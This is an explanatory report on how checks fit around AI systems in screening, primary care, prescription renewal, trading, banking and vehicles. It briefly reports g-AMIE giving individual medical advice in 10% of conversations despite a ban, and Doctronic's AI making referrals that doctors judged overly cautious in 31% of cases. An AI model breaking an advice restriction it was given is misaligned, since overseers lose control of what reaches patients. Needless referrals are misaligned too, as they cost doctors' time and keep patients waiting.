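Interval cancers are the best guide to what the lighter checking missed. The trial showed, as intended, that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than a set margin. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* makes the stronger claim that AI-supported screening reduces later diagnoses by 12%. But that difference wasn't statistically significant, and it amounts to about 82 women with interval cancers against 93.

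Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 in the AI group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Without the AI, most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have been found within two years. Finding them early may still have helped, since most were small invasive cancers that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. But some might never have caused harm, and none of these figures measures deaths.

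The risk score was also much better at picking out cancers that radiologists can see. In a Norwegian study of past scans, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the scans for more than half of the interval cancers in that study. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but did no better on interval cancers, at 44.5%.

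### Interrupting by severity: Penda Health

Penda Health, a company that provides primary care in Nairobi, uses AI to check its clinicians' decisions, whereas in MASAI, AI helped people check scans. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's tool, AI Consult. Whenever a clinician fills in an important part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or medications, and moves on, the software sends the record so far to a language model. The model returns green, yellow or red. Green produces a tick, yellow produces a bell that the clinician can open or ignore, and red produces a pop-up that she has to acknowledge before continuing, though she can still keep her original decision.

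Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable changing it, so Penda moved the check earlier. It also chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models, because late advice was no use, and brought the average response time below three seconds. The green tick saved time too, because without it clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

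For the study, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 of the 39,849 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about 5.5 fewer per 100 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about 7.2 fewer per 100 visits).

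The colours partly matched the doctors' ratings, as these error rates show.

| Colour of the tool's last response | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

A clinician who treats green as proof that her treatment is right will be wrong about a third of the time, by the raters' standards. The colours didn't help with choosing diagnostic tests, where the error rate was about 30% for every colour.

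An alert also has to change what the clinician does. At first, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning in the group with the tool, and the AI would have flagged about as many in the group without it. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could have been chance. Penda then made the tool more reliable, coached its staff and told each clinician how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% in the group with the tool, while the share the AI would have flagged in the other group stayed at 40%.

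Checking with the tool also lengthened the median visit from 13.0 to 16.4 minutes. At that rate, roughly 48 extra minutes of clinicians' time avoids one treatment error and about 0.8 of a diagnostic error. A clinician who worked for eight hours without gaps between visits would see 29 patients instead of 37, so a busy clinic has to weigh the longer queue against the errors avoided.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped to analyse it. The raters judged visits from the clinicians' notes, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could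 be due to chance, and only about 40% of patients responded.

A later trial measured patients' health directly by counting treatment failures within 14 days. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that researchers enrolled 9,691 patients in 16 clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the AI. According to ReachMD, treatment failed in 2.2% of cases with the AI and 2.0% without it. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool was safe and improved decisions but did not significantly change short-term outcomes.

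These results are compatible with the fall in errors. If one treatment error in 50 leads to a treatment failure within two weeks, avoiding 7.2 errors per 100 visits prevents about 0.14 failures per 100 visits. A trial of this size would probably detect a benefit only if the failure rate fell from 2% to about 1.3%, and probably further, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Two weeks is also too short to see harm from, say, untreated high blood pressure. Still, a designer shouldn't assume that every error a panel of doctors finds seriously harms the patient.

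### Approval before advice: g-AMIE

Google's g-AMIE interviews patients by text about their symptoms and medical history, but is designed to withhold its conclusions until a doctor has approved them. A separate component screens each reply and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or recommendation for that patient. After the interview, the system drafts a case note and a message to the patient. A doctor can edit both, approve the message or arrange a follow-up consultation.

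Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested g-AMIE on 60 scenarios with actors as patients. They compared it with early-career doctors and with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all working under the same ban on giving advice. g-AMIE's top-ranked diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the doctors and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Its full list of diagnoses included the correct one in 91.7% of scenarios. Raters found that g-AMIE broke the ban by giving individual advice in 10% of its conversations.

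Experienced doctors took about 40% less time to review a g-AMIE case than doctors in an earlier study took to carry out a full text consultation. This saves time for the doctor but not for the patient, who has to wait until a doctor is free to review the case. That wait could be acceptable for a persistent rash but not for a suspected stroke.

Independent doctors rated each case before and after the reviewer's edits. They found that the edits improved the diagnosis in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. They approved of the reviewer's final decision in only half of the cases, and their most common complaint was about how she had edited the note.

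This means a designer can't assume that a doctor's review will catch a high share of errors. An interface that asked the doctor to confirm a few dangerous possibilities might do more good than one that invited her to rewrite the note. The result doesn't prove that a hospital could do without the review, because reviewers also corrected invented details and added advice to seek more urgent care, and 60 cases are too few to show how often a doctor would prevent a disaster.

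The patients were actors, the clinicians weren't used to working this way, and an automatic grader produced the accuracy figures. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates the clinicians.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. The system is eventually meant to send routine renewals to the pharmacy without a doctor's approval. A chatbot asks the patient about symptoms, side effects and other medicines, and the system refers the case to a clinician if it finds a problem or is uncertain, according to Medical Economics (2026).

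The pilot covers about 190 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the system from issuing new prescriptions, changing a treatment or renewing controlled or addictive drugs. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* also lists pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables as excluded from renewal. These exclusions keep the AI away from many of the drugs where a mistake or deliberate misuse would do the most harm, though they don't make it more accurate.

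Reports differ on how many decisions doctors must review before the system acts alone. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says doctors review the first 250 patients as they apply and the next 1,000 afterwards. Medical Economics and Becker's Hospital Review say doctors review the first 250 in each drug class. The difference is large, because 250 patients across 190 drugs is little more than one per drug.

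Even 250 reviews per class can't rule out rare mistakes. If doctors find no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include 120 dangerous ones. Reviewing 1,250 and finding none would reduce the upper limit to about 0.24%.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported in August, seven months into the pilot, that the system was still in its first phase, with doctors reviewing its decisions. Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information about the rest, which went to a second doctor. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommendations. The AI did not recommend renewal in the other 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of the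 clinical referrals overly cautious.

These figures give a rough catch rate if all the declined requests were clinical referrals and the doctors were right. Out of 100 requests, the AI rightly held back about 19 and needlessly held back about 9. It also recommended 6 or 7 that the first doctor questioned, including about 2 that neither doctor approved. The catch rate is about 75% if every question from the first doctor counts as an error, and 90% if one doctor's approval is enough. The false alarm rate is between 11% and 12% either way. Doctronic's own doctors made these judgements, and the state has started an independent review.

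Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's chief executives, said the company can adjust the system to approve more requests. That would reduce false alarms but probably let more unsuitable renewals through. A needless referral takes a few minutes of a doctor's time and perhaps makes the patient wait a day, while a harmful renewal could put a patient in hospital. A 12% false alarm rate may therefore be acceptable, as long as patients get an answer before their tablets run out.

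In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, saying it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. State officials replied that they vet each company's safety plan thoroughly, and have since set up a joint working group with the board. In a status report about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents, although outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit. It didn't yet have strong evidence that patients benefited.

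Doctronic plans to check 10% of the AI's decisions in the second phase and a random sample in the third. This could work for drugs where a mistake takes weeks to do harm, because a doctor who finds the mistake can phone the patient in time. But it directly protects only the patients whose cases she reads, and helps the others only by revealing a fault that the company can fix.

### Testing the check or the whole system

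Comparing clinics with and without an AI tool can show whether the whole arrangement works, but not whether it checks the right cases.

| Study | What it measured | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Workload, cancers found, false positives and interval cancers | A checking rule combined with AI marks on the scans |
| Penda Health, Korom and colleagues | Errors in notes, length of visits and patients' own reports | The whole tool |
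| Penda Health, later trial | Treatment failures within 14 days | The whole tool |
| g-AMIE | Accuracy, quality of notes and doctors' time, with actors as patients | The whole system, plus the effect of the doctor's edits |
| Utah pilot | Agreement between the AI and doctors | The AI's choice of cases to refer, with no comparison group |

MASAI comes closest to a trial of a checking rule on real patients. It compared having two readers for every scan with an AI group in which each scan had one or two readers, depending on risk. But radiologists in the AI group also saw the AI's marks, so they might have detected more cancers because of the marks rather than the allocation of readers. A third group, with readers allocated by risk score but no marks on the scans, would separate the two effects.

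Penda could test its own rule with little extra work, because its software can already record alerts without displaying them. It did this during the first study when it reviewed the visits of clinicians without the tool. Penda could use the same feature to hide a random half of the yellow alerts from clinicians who have the tool. If errors were equally common either way, Penda could drop the yellow alerts and save clinicians the time they spend reading them.

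Checking a random sample of the renewals the AI approves in Utah would show how often it misses a problem. To find out whether faster renewals keep people healthier, the state would also have to compare patients who use the system with similar patients who wait for a doctor, and count how many in each group run out of medicine or end up in hospital.

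## Finance

A financial firm can usually estimate the cost of a mistake more easily than a hospital can, because most of what it stands to lose is money. The time available for checking varies by task, however. A trading program may have a fraction of a second before a price moves, a shopper will wait a few seconds for a card payment, and a business applying for a loan expects to wait hours or days.

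### Trading in fractions of a second

In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built HFTBench, a simulated stock exchange, to test language models that trade under time pressure. They replayed second-by-second prices of Nvidia and Amazon shares from 5 August 2024 and gave each model $10,000. Whenever the gap between the buying and selling prices exceeded 2%, the models had to decide what to do. The price each model got worsened steadily the longer it took to respond.

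The models were two versions of Qwen2.5, with 14 billion (14B) and 7 billion (7B) parameters. Kang and colleagues made them faster by rounding the numbers inside them from 16 bits to 8 or 4. Rounding to 8 bits barely affects a model's answers, but 4 bits can ruin them, so some of the rounded versions used 4 bits only in the layers that tolerated it best.

| Model | Rounding | Response time | Yield for the day |
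|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 16 bits | 1,302 ms | 17.20% |
| 14B | 8 bits | 801 ms | 23.14% |
| 14B | 4 bits in 20% of layers, 8 in the rest | 713 ms | 26.52% |
| 14B | 4 bits in 40% of layers, 8 in the rest | 623 ms | 12.93% |
| 14B | 4 bits in 60% of layers, 8 in the rest | 558 ms | 0.00% |
| 7B | 16 bits | 619 ms | −3.28% |
| 7B | 8 bits | 394 ms | −12.94% |
| 7B | 4 bits in 10% of layers, 8 in the rest | 386 ms | −7.25% |

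Speed helped only a model that already made good decisions. Rounding the 14B model to 8 bits saved 501 milliseconds and added 5.94 percentage points to its yield, or $594. Since its decisions should have been almost the same, most of that gain probably came from speed, at about $1.20 per millisecond over the day. Further rounding cut the response time from 713 to 623 milliseconds, which should have added about one more point at that rate. Instead, the yield fell by 13.6 points because the extra rounding damaged the model's decisions.

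The 7B model lost money at every speed reported. At 619 milliseconds it lost 3.28%, while the 14B model gained 12.93% at about the same speed (623 milliseconds). Running the 7B model faster did not make up for its bad trades, and both faster versions lost more than the slow one.

None of these models had a separate check, so the experiment compares only fast answers. The results suggest that a check adding 100 milliseconds to every decision would cost the 14B model about $120 over the day, at $1.20 per millisecond. To be worthwhile, it would have to prevent more than $120 in losses from bad trades. A check that took three seconds would cost more than the model earned.

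The best speed also depends on the task. When Kang and colleagues had models play the fighting game Street Fighter, a 3-billion-parameter model that took about 200 milliseconds per move did best. The game accepts only about five actions a second, so responding faster gave no advantage. Compressing the model further reduced its response time to 178 milliseconds but cut its win rate against the uncompressed version from 80% to 12.5%.

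The yields are a poor guide to real profits. At 26.52% a day, $10,000 would grow to about $1.1 million in 20 trading days. The simulation covered two shares on one day, when stock markets worldwide were falling sharply. Gaps of 2% are rare in heavily traded shares. Kang and colleagues also note that real traders close such gaps within milliseconds, so a model that needs 713 milliseconds would usually be too late.

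Even the ranking of the versions is uncertain. The two fastest 7B versions differed by only 8 milliseconds in response time but by 5.69 points in yield. That gap is larger than the 3.38 points between the best 14B version and the next best, so the apparent optimum at 713 milliseconds could be partly luck. Kang and colleagues also reported only the best of several compression settings for each model, which favours settings that happened to suit that day. A trader would need to choose the setting using some days and test it on others.

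Other research on trading agents often has similar gaps. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 185 studies, in a search that ran to 30 September. In 80 of them, a system chose trades and the researchers measured the results on past data, in a simulation or in a live market. These agents typically read prices and news, recall earlier trades, reason about what to do, place orders and adapt to the outcome.

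Of those 80 studies, 47 reported transaction costs and 47 explained how orders would be carried out. Fifty split their data by date, which helps keep future information out of the test, and 48 controlled for survivorship bias, the error of testing only on companies that are still in business. Omitting these steps can make a loss look like a profit. For example, an agent that makes 100 trades a day and gains 0.05% on each appears to earn about 5% a day, but if each trade costs 0.06%, it loses about 1% a day.

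### Limits on what a trading system can do

No person can review a trade in 700 milliseconds, but a computer can compare an order with a preset limit in far less time. This check can detect that an order is a hundred times larger than usual, or that the firm has already bought more than it can afford, but it can't determine whether buying Nvidia shares is wise.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, 15c3-5, in 2010. The rule requires US brokers that send orders directly to exchanges to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The controls must also be designed to block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. A broker has to review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive has to certify that the controls comply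 with the rule.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a broker without adequate limits lost over $460 million. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

The failure began with the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, a technician installing new code missed one of eight servers. That server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code had reused the setting that switched the old code on. The old code should have stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold what the customer wanted. But in 2005 Knight had moved the function that kept count and hadn't retested the old code, so the server kept sending orders.

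A limit on the size of each order would probably not have stopped Knight's unwanted trades, because they averaged about 100 shares each. Knight needed a limit on the total. It had set one of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but no software enforced it. Knight ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at a steady rate, the account would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

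Knight relied on people to notice instead. Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened, but the monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Staff then tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those servers too. Each minute cost about $10 million on average, so at that rate even finding the right fix in five minutes would have meant losing about $50 million.

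The natural fallback was to disconnect the system and look for the fault afterwards, but Knight had no clear instructions about when to do that. Disconnecting would have stopped the losses from growing with every new order, though Knight would still have been left with the shares it already held.

Several slower checks before trading began could have prevented the failure. The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have found the missed server. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the old code in the hour and a half before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Less than a year earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks generated price quotes from test data. It fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems had enough protection against mistaken orders.

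An automatic limit would sometimes stop legitimate trading. If each false alarm had cost Knight $100,000 in lost business, 4,600 of them would have cost as much as this one failure. Knight also paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

The same limits work for a trading agent built on a language model, because they don't depend on how the agent chose its orders. But they won't stop an agent that makes bad trades of a normal size. The 7B model in HFTBench lost at most $1,294 in a day, far too little to breach a firm's capital limit. A rule that stopped trading after a 3% loss would have stopped all three versions of the model. But the rule might also stop a good model after an unlucky morning, so a firm has to weigh the losses it avoids against the profits it gives up.

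### Card payments in seconds

Online shoppers in the European Union often have to prove their identity in two ways, for example with a password and a phone. This check, called *strong customer authentication*, verifies the payment but adds some delay. EU technical standards let a payment provider skip it for a remote payment if the provider judges the payment low risk using real-time analysis and has a low enough overall fraud rate. Larger payments require a lower fraud rate.

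| Card payment of up to | Highest fraud rate allowed | Expected fraud loss on a payment of that size |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €0.13 |
| €250 | 0.06% | €0.15 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €0.05 |

The last column is the amount multiplied by the fraud rate, assuming that the provider only just meets the limit and that fraud makes up the same share of the money at every payment size. A provider with a fraud rate of 0.05% could skip authentication for payments up to €250, but not for one of €400.

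The rule therefore doesn't hold the expected loss constant. If the EU accepted an expected loss of €0.13 on every payment, it would allow a fraud rate of 0.026% at €500, 2.6 times the actual limit. Being stricter with the largest payments makes sense if losing €500 at once does more harm than losing €100 five times.

Skipping authentication can be worthwhile when fraud is rare. Suppose authentication takes 20 seconds, which the shopper values at €0.10, 2% of shoppers give up at this step, and the shop makes €10 on each sale. Lost sales then cost an average of €0.20 per payment, which brings the total cost of authentication to €0.30. On a €100 payment with a fraud rate of 0.13%, authentication can save at most €0.13. At a fraud rate of 1%, it could save up to €1.

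The provider's average fraud rate alone is a poor guide to individual payments. Suppose the average is 0.1%, but the provider's risk analysis can separate the safest 90% of payments, with a rate of 0.02%, from the remaining 10%, with a rate of 0.82%. The expected loss on a €100 payment is then €0.02 in the safer group and €0.82 in the riskier one. If authentication costs €0.30 per payment, the provider should skip it for the safer group and require it for the riskier one. The rule allows this because the exemption is optional and applies only to payments that the analysis finds low risk.

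The measured fraud rate can also understate the risk of skipping authentication. It covers payments with and without authentication, so a provider that authenticates most payments may have a low rate partly because of the check it now wants to skip. If it skips the check more often, criminals may notice. The provider has to keep measuring its fraud rate and stop using the exemption if the rate stays above the limit for two quarters in a row. A new kind of fraud could continue for months before the provider had to stop, unless its own analysis caught the fraud sooner.

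Under EU law, when a provider doesn't require strong authentication, the customer generally owes nothing for a payment she didn't authorise, unless she acted fraudulently. Because the customer usually doesn't bear the loss, a company that saves time by skipping the check has a reason to skip it only when the risk is small. The clinic that sent out unchecked appointment letters had no such incentive, because patients bore most of the loss.

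### Loans and reports in hours

A bank can usually afford to have somebody check the work behind a business loan decision. If it uses a statistical model to score thousands of applicants, reviewing every score by hand would be expensive, so banks test the model itself, which they call *validation*. A validated model's scores are still fast answers rather than verified ones if the bank acts on them without checking each one.

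How thoroughly a bank should validate a model depends on what the bank uses it for. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators in April, replaced guidance from 2011. The new guidance bases a model's importance, or *materiality*, on its exposure and purpose. *Exposure* is how much the model's output affects the bank's business decisions, which the bank might measure by the size of the loan portfolio. *Purpose* is what the model is for, so a model that helps the bank meet a legal requirement can be very important even if little money depends on it.

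A bank may only need to keep track of an immaterial model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. A material model needs more rigorous testing. Experts examine its design and assumptions, compare its predictions with what later happened, and keep monitoring it as conditions change. They need enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed.

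Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a fault that would lose the bank 0.1% of the portfolio, and a $100,000 validation finds 80% of such faults. For a $50 million portfolio, the fault would cost $50,000, so validation saves only $4,000 on average. For a $5 billion portfolio, it saves $400,000 on average. The bank should pay for the validation for the larger portfolio and look for a less expensive check for the smaller one.

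A bank that assesses each model separately can miss a fault that several models share. A hundred models with $50 million portfolios cover as much lending as one model with a $5 billion portfolio, and they could all fail together if they rely on the same faulty data. The regulators therefore advise banks to assess the combined risk of their models as well as the risk of each one.

Banks normally validate a model before they first use it, but the regulators accept that an urgent need may not leave time for this. The bank should then pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them, and consider restricting how it uses the model. For example, a bank that needed a new lending model immediately could limit it to 1,000 loans of up to $10,000 each until validation was finished, which would put at most $10 million at stake.

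This guidance is advice, so regulators won't criticise a bank simply for not following it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it leaves out AI agents and generative AI, which includes language models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explains in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that these technologies are new and changing quickly. The regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use them.

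A language model may do some of the work behind a loan, such as copying figures from a company's accounts into a summary. Software can test whether the assets in the summary equal liabilities plus equity, which will catch many single misread figures. The test won't catch the error if the model reads a table in thousands of dollars as if it were in dollars, because every figure shrinks by the same factor and the accounts still balance. Somebody has to check the units in the heading of the original table.

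Suppose 2% of the summaries contain a serious error, and each error loses the bank $20,000 on average. Having an analyst spend half an hour comparing a summary with the original costs $40 and catches 80% of these errors, which prevents an average loss of $320 per summary. If the loan decision is due tomorrow, the check doesn't delay it. If the summary is only for a colleague who will read the full accounts anyway, an error might waste $10 of his time, and the same $40 check would save an average of 16 cents.

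### AI agents in banks

On 4 November, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for the examiners who inspect banks. It covers the part of the field that the April guidance had left out. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for artificial intelligence, and the framework isn't limited to systems that outperform people. The OCC prepared it with the help of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

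Examiners are to expect stronger controls where a failure would do more harm. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the factors they may consider, including whether an action can be reversed, how it could affect customers, and what the system is allowed to do. A simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Higher-risk uses include agents that make payments and systems that release payments held for suspected fraud.

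The size of the payment matters too, because the acceptance threshold rises with the loss. Suppose reviewing a held transfer costs $15 in staff time and delay, and a wrongly released transfer loses the full amount. An agent that is 97% sure a transfer is genuine should release a $200 transfer but send a $2,000 one to a reviewer.

The OCC sorts uses of AI into four illustrative tiers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes the lowest, Tier 4, as use under human control that exposes no customer or financial data. In the highest, Tier 1, the system has significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances. The tiers don't come with fixed controls, and the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

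Validating an agent once may not be enough. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that an agent can give different outputs to the same request, and that its behaviour can change when a supplier updates the model or somebody rewrites its instructions. A bank could rerun a fixed set of graded cases after each change and audit a sample of the agent's decisions in between.

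The framework also covers whether the people overseeing a high-stakes system have enough information, authority and practical ability to step in. Knight's staff had the authority to disconnect their system but lacked the information to do so in time. Regulators seem aware of this problem. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported, citing unnamed sources, that examiners were asking banks whether they had "kill switches" for their AI systems. By October, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), they were also asking what stops an agent from exceeding its authority.

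A kill switch that a person has to press is too slow for an agent that can make hundreds of payments a minute. If the agent makes 200 payments a minute at $500 each, it could send out $300,000 in the three minutes a person might take to react. An automatic cap of $20,000 a minute would reduce that to $60,000, and the bank could set it without knowing what might go wrong.

Unlike the EU's rules on card fraud, neither the April guidance nor the OCC's framework sets a maximum error rate. One reason may be that victims usually report card fraud within weeks, so a provider can measure its fraud rate every quarter, whereas a bad loan may take years to fail. A bank that waited for the results before correcting its model would make many more bad loans.

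## Vehicles and other systems that act on their own

A moving machine's situation changes while a check runs, so doing nothing is also an action. A car that delays braking while its software checks an obstacle keeps moving towards it, whereas a bank can hold a payment for review and the money stays where it is.

The table shows a car travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) towards an obstacle 40 metres away. It assumes that the car brakes only after the check and then slows by 7 metres a second every second.

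| Length of check | Distance covered during the check | Total distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 2 metres | 31 metres | Stops 9 metres short |
| 1 second | 20 metres | 49 metres | Hits the obstacle at 39 km/h |
| 3 seconds | 60 metres | 89 metres | Hits the obstacle at 72 km/h, before the check ends |

Braking alone takes 28.6 metres, so the car can spend at most 0.57 seconds on the check and still stop before the obstacle. Beyond that limit, the impact speed rises steeply with the delay. If the car brakes a tenth of a second too late, it hits the obstacle at 19 km/h.

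Slowing down gives the car more time to check. At 10 metres a second it needs only 7 metres to stop, which leaves 3.3 seconds for the check, nearly six times as long. The car can also brake gently during the check and release the brakes if the alarm is false. If it slows by 3 metres a second during the one-second check and then brakes hard, it stops after 39 metres, just short of the obstacle.

### The one-second delay in Tempe

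On the evening of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car running Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 20 metres a second. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

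Uber's software classed a situation as an emergency when avoiding a collision would take harder or more sudden braking than its normal limits allowed. It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
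|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected an unknown object, and the system predicted that it would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | The classification switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | The system classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would travel along the next lane |
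| 1.5 | 70 km/h | The system detected an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | The system predicted a collision that it could no longer steer around, and the one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | The delay ended, and the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | The operator took the steering wheel |

The recorded speeds suggest that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began and travelled about 19 metres during it. Tempe police calculated that the car could slow by about 9 metres per second every second on that road. Braking that hard from the start of the delay would have stopped it in about 21 metres, perhaps just in time. The same braking, begun at the end of the delay, would have cut the impact speed only to about 58 km/h.

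However, removing the delay alone would probably have changed little. The software was designed to slow the car gradually when it couldn't avoid a collision within its normal braking limits, rather than brake hard to soften the impact. Without the delay, it would have started the gradual slowdown a second earlier. Even if it had braked as hard as it was allowed to, the limit on how suddenly it could brake means the car would still have hit her at roughly 50 to 55 km/h.

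The software took 4.4 seconds after detecting the woman to recognise the emergency, and the delay doesn't explain that either. Every time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing the road. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. She was streaming a video and looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent it. Uber's system relied on the operator as its main safeguard in an emergency, but it didn't alert her when the delay began.

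The NTSB also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. With its braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three, though the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The NTSB also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as factors.

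Uber was right to worry about false alarms, but a delay is hard to justify when a real emergency can kill someone. Suppose a needless emergency stop costs $1,000 on average, including the occasional rear-end collision, and a one-second delay in a real emergency adds $1 million in expected harm. Even if the delay prevented every needless stop, it would be worthwhile only if fewer than about one in a thousand alarms were real.

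After the crash, Uber removed the delay, let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe, and allowed more sudden braking. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms hadn't increased, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h.

### A simple monitor and a fallback

Engineers can use a complicated controller without trusting it. A simple monitor checks each command the controller proposes within a fixed time, and a simple backup takes over if the command fails the check or arrives too late.

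This design is known as the *Simplex architecture*. According to Crenshaw (2008), the computer scientist Lui Sha described it in 2001 in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with the example of sorting a list. One program is fast, but nobody has managed to prove that it works. Another, Bubble Sort, is slow but proven correct. The system gives the fast program a time limit and prevents it from adding, deleting or changing items. If the program finishes in time, the system goes through its output once to check the order. If the output is late or wrong, the system uses Bubble Sort to sort the list.

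The answer is then always right, however bad the fast program is. The time limit still has to leave room for the backup. If the list has to be ready in 10 seconds, and Bubble Sort takes 6 seconds and the check takes 1, the fast program can run for at most 3 seconds.

A sorted list is easy to check, but a monitor often can't determine whether a steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to check whether the machine would still be in a safe state after carrying out the command. *Certified Control* (2021) uses the term *recovery region* for the states from which the backup can always regain control and keep the machine safe.

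For the car in the earlier example, the backup might simply brake. Suppose the monitor runs every tenth of a second. The car needs 28.6 metres to brake and could travel another 2 metres before the next check, so the monitor has to intervene when an obstacle is 30.6 metres away. While the obstacle is further away, the complex controller can stay in control, because the backup can still stop the car if the next command is bad.

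Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight software is sophisticated and works well in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller is based on simpler methods from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

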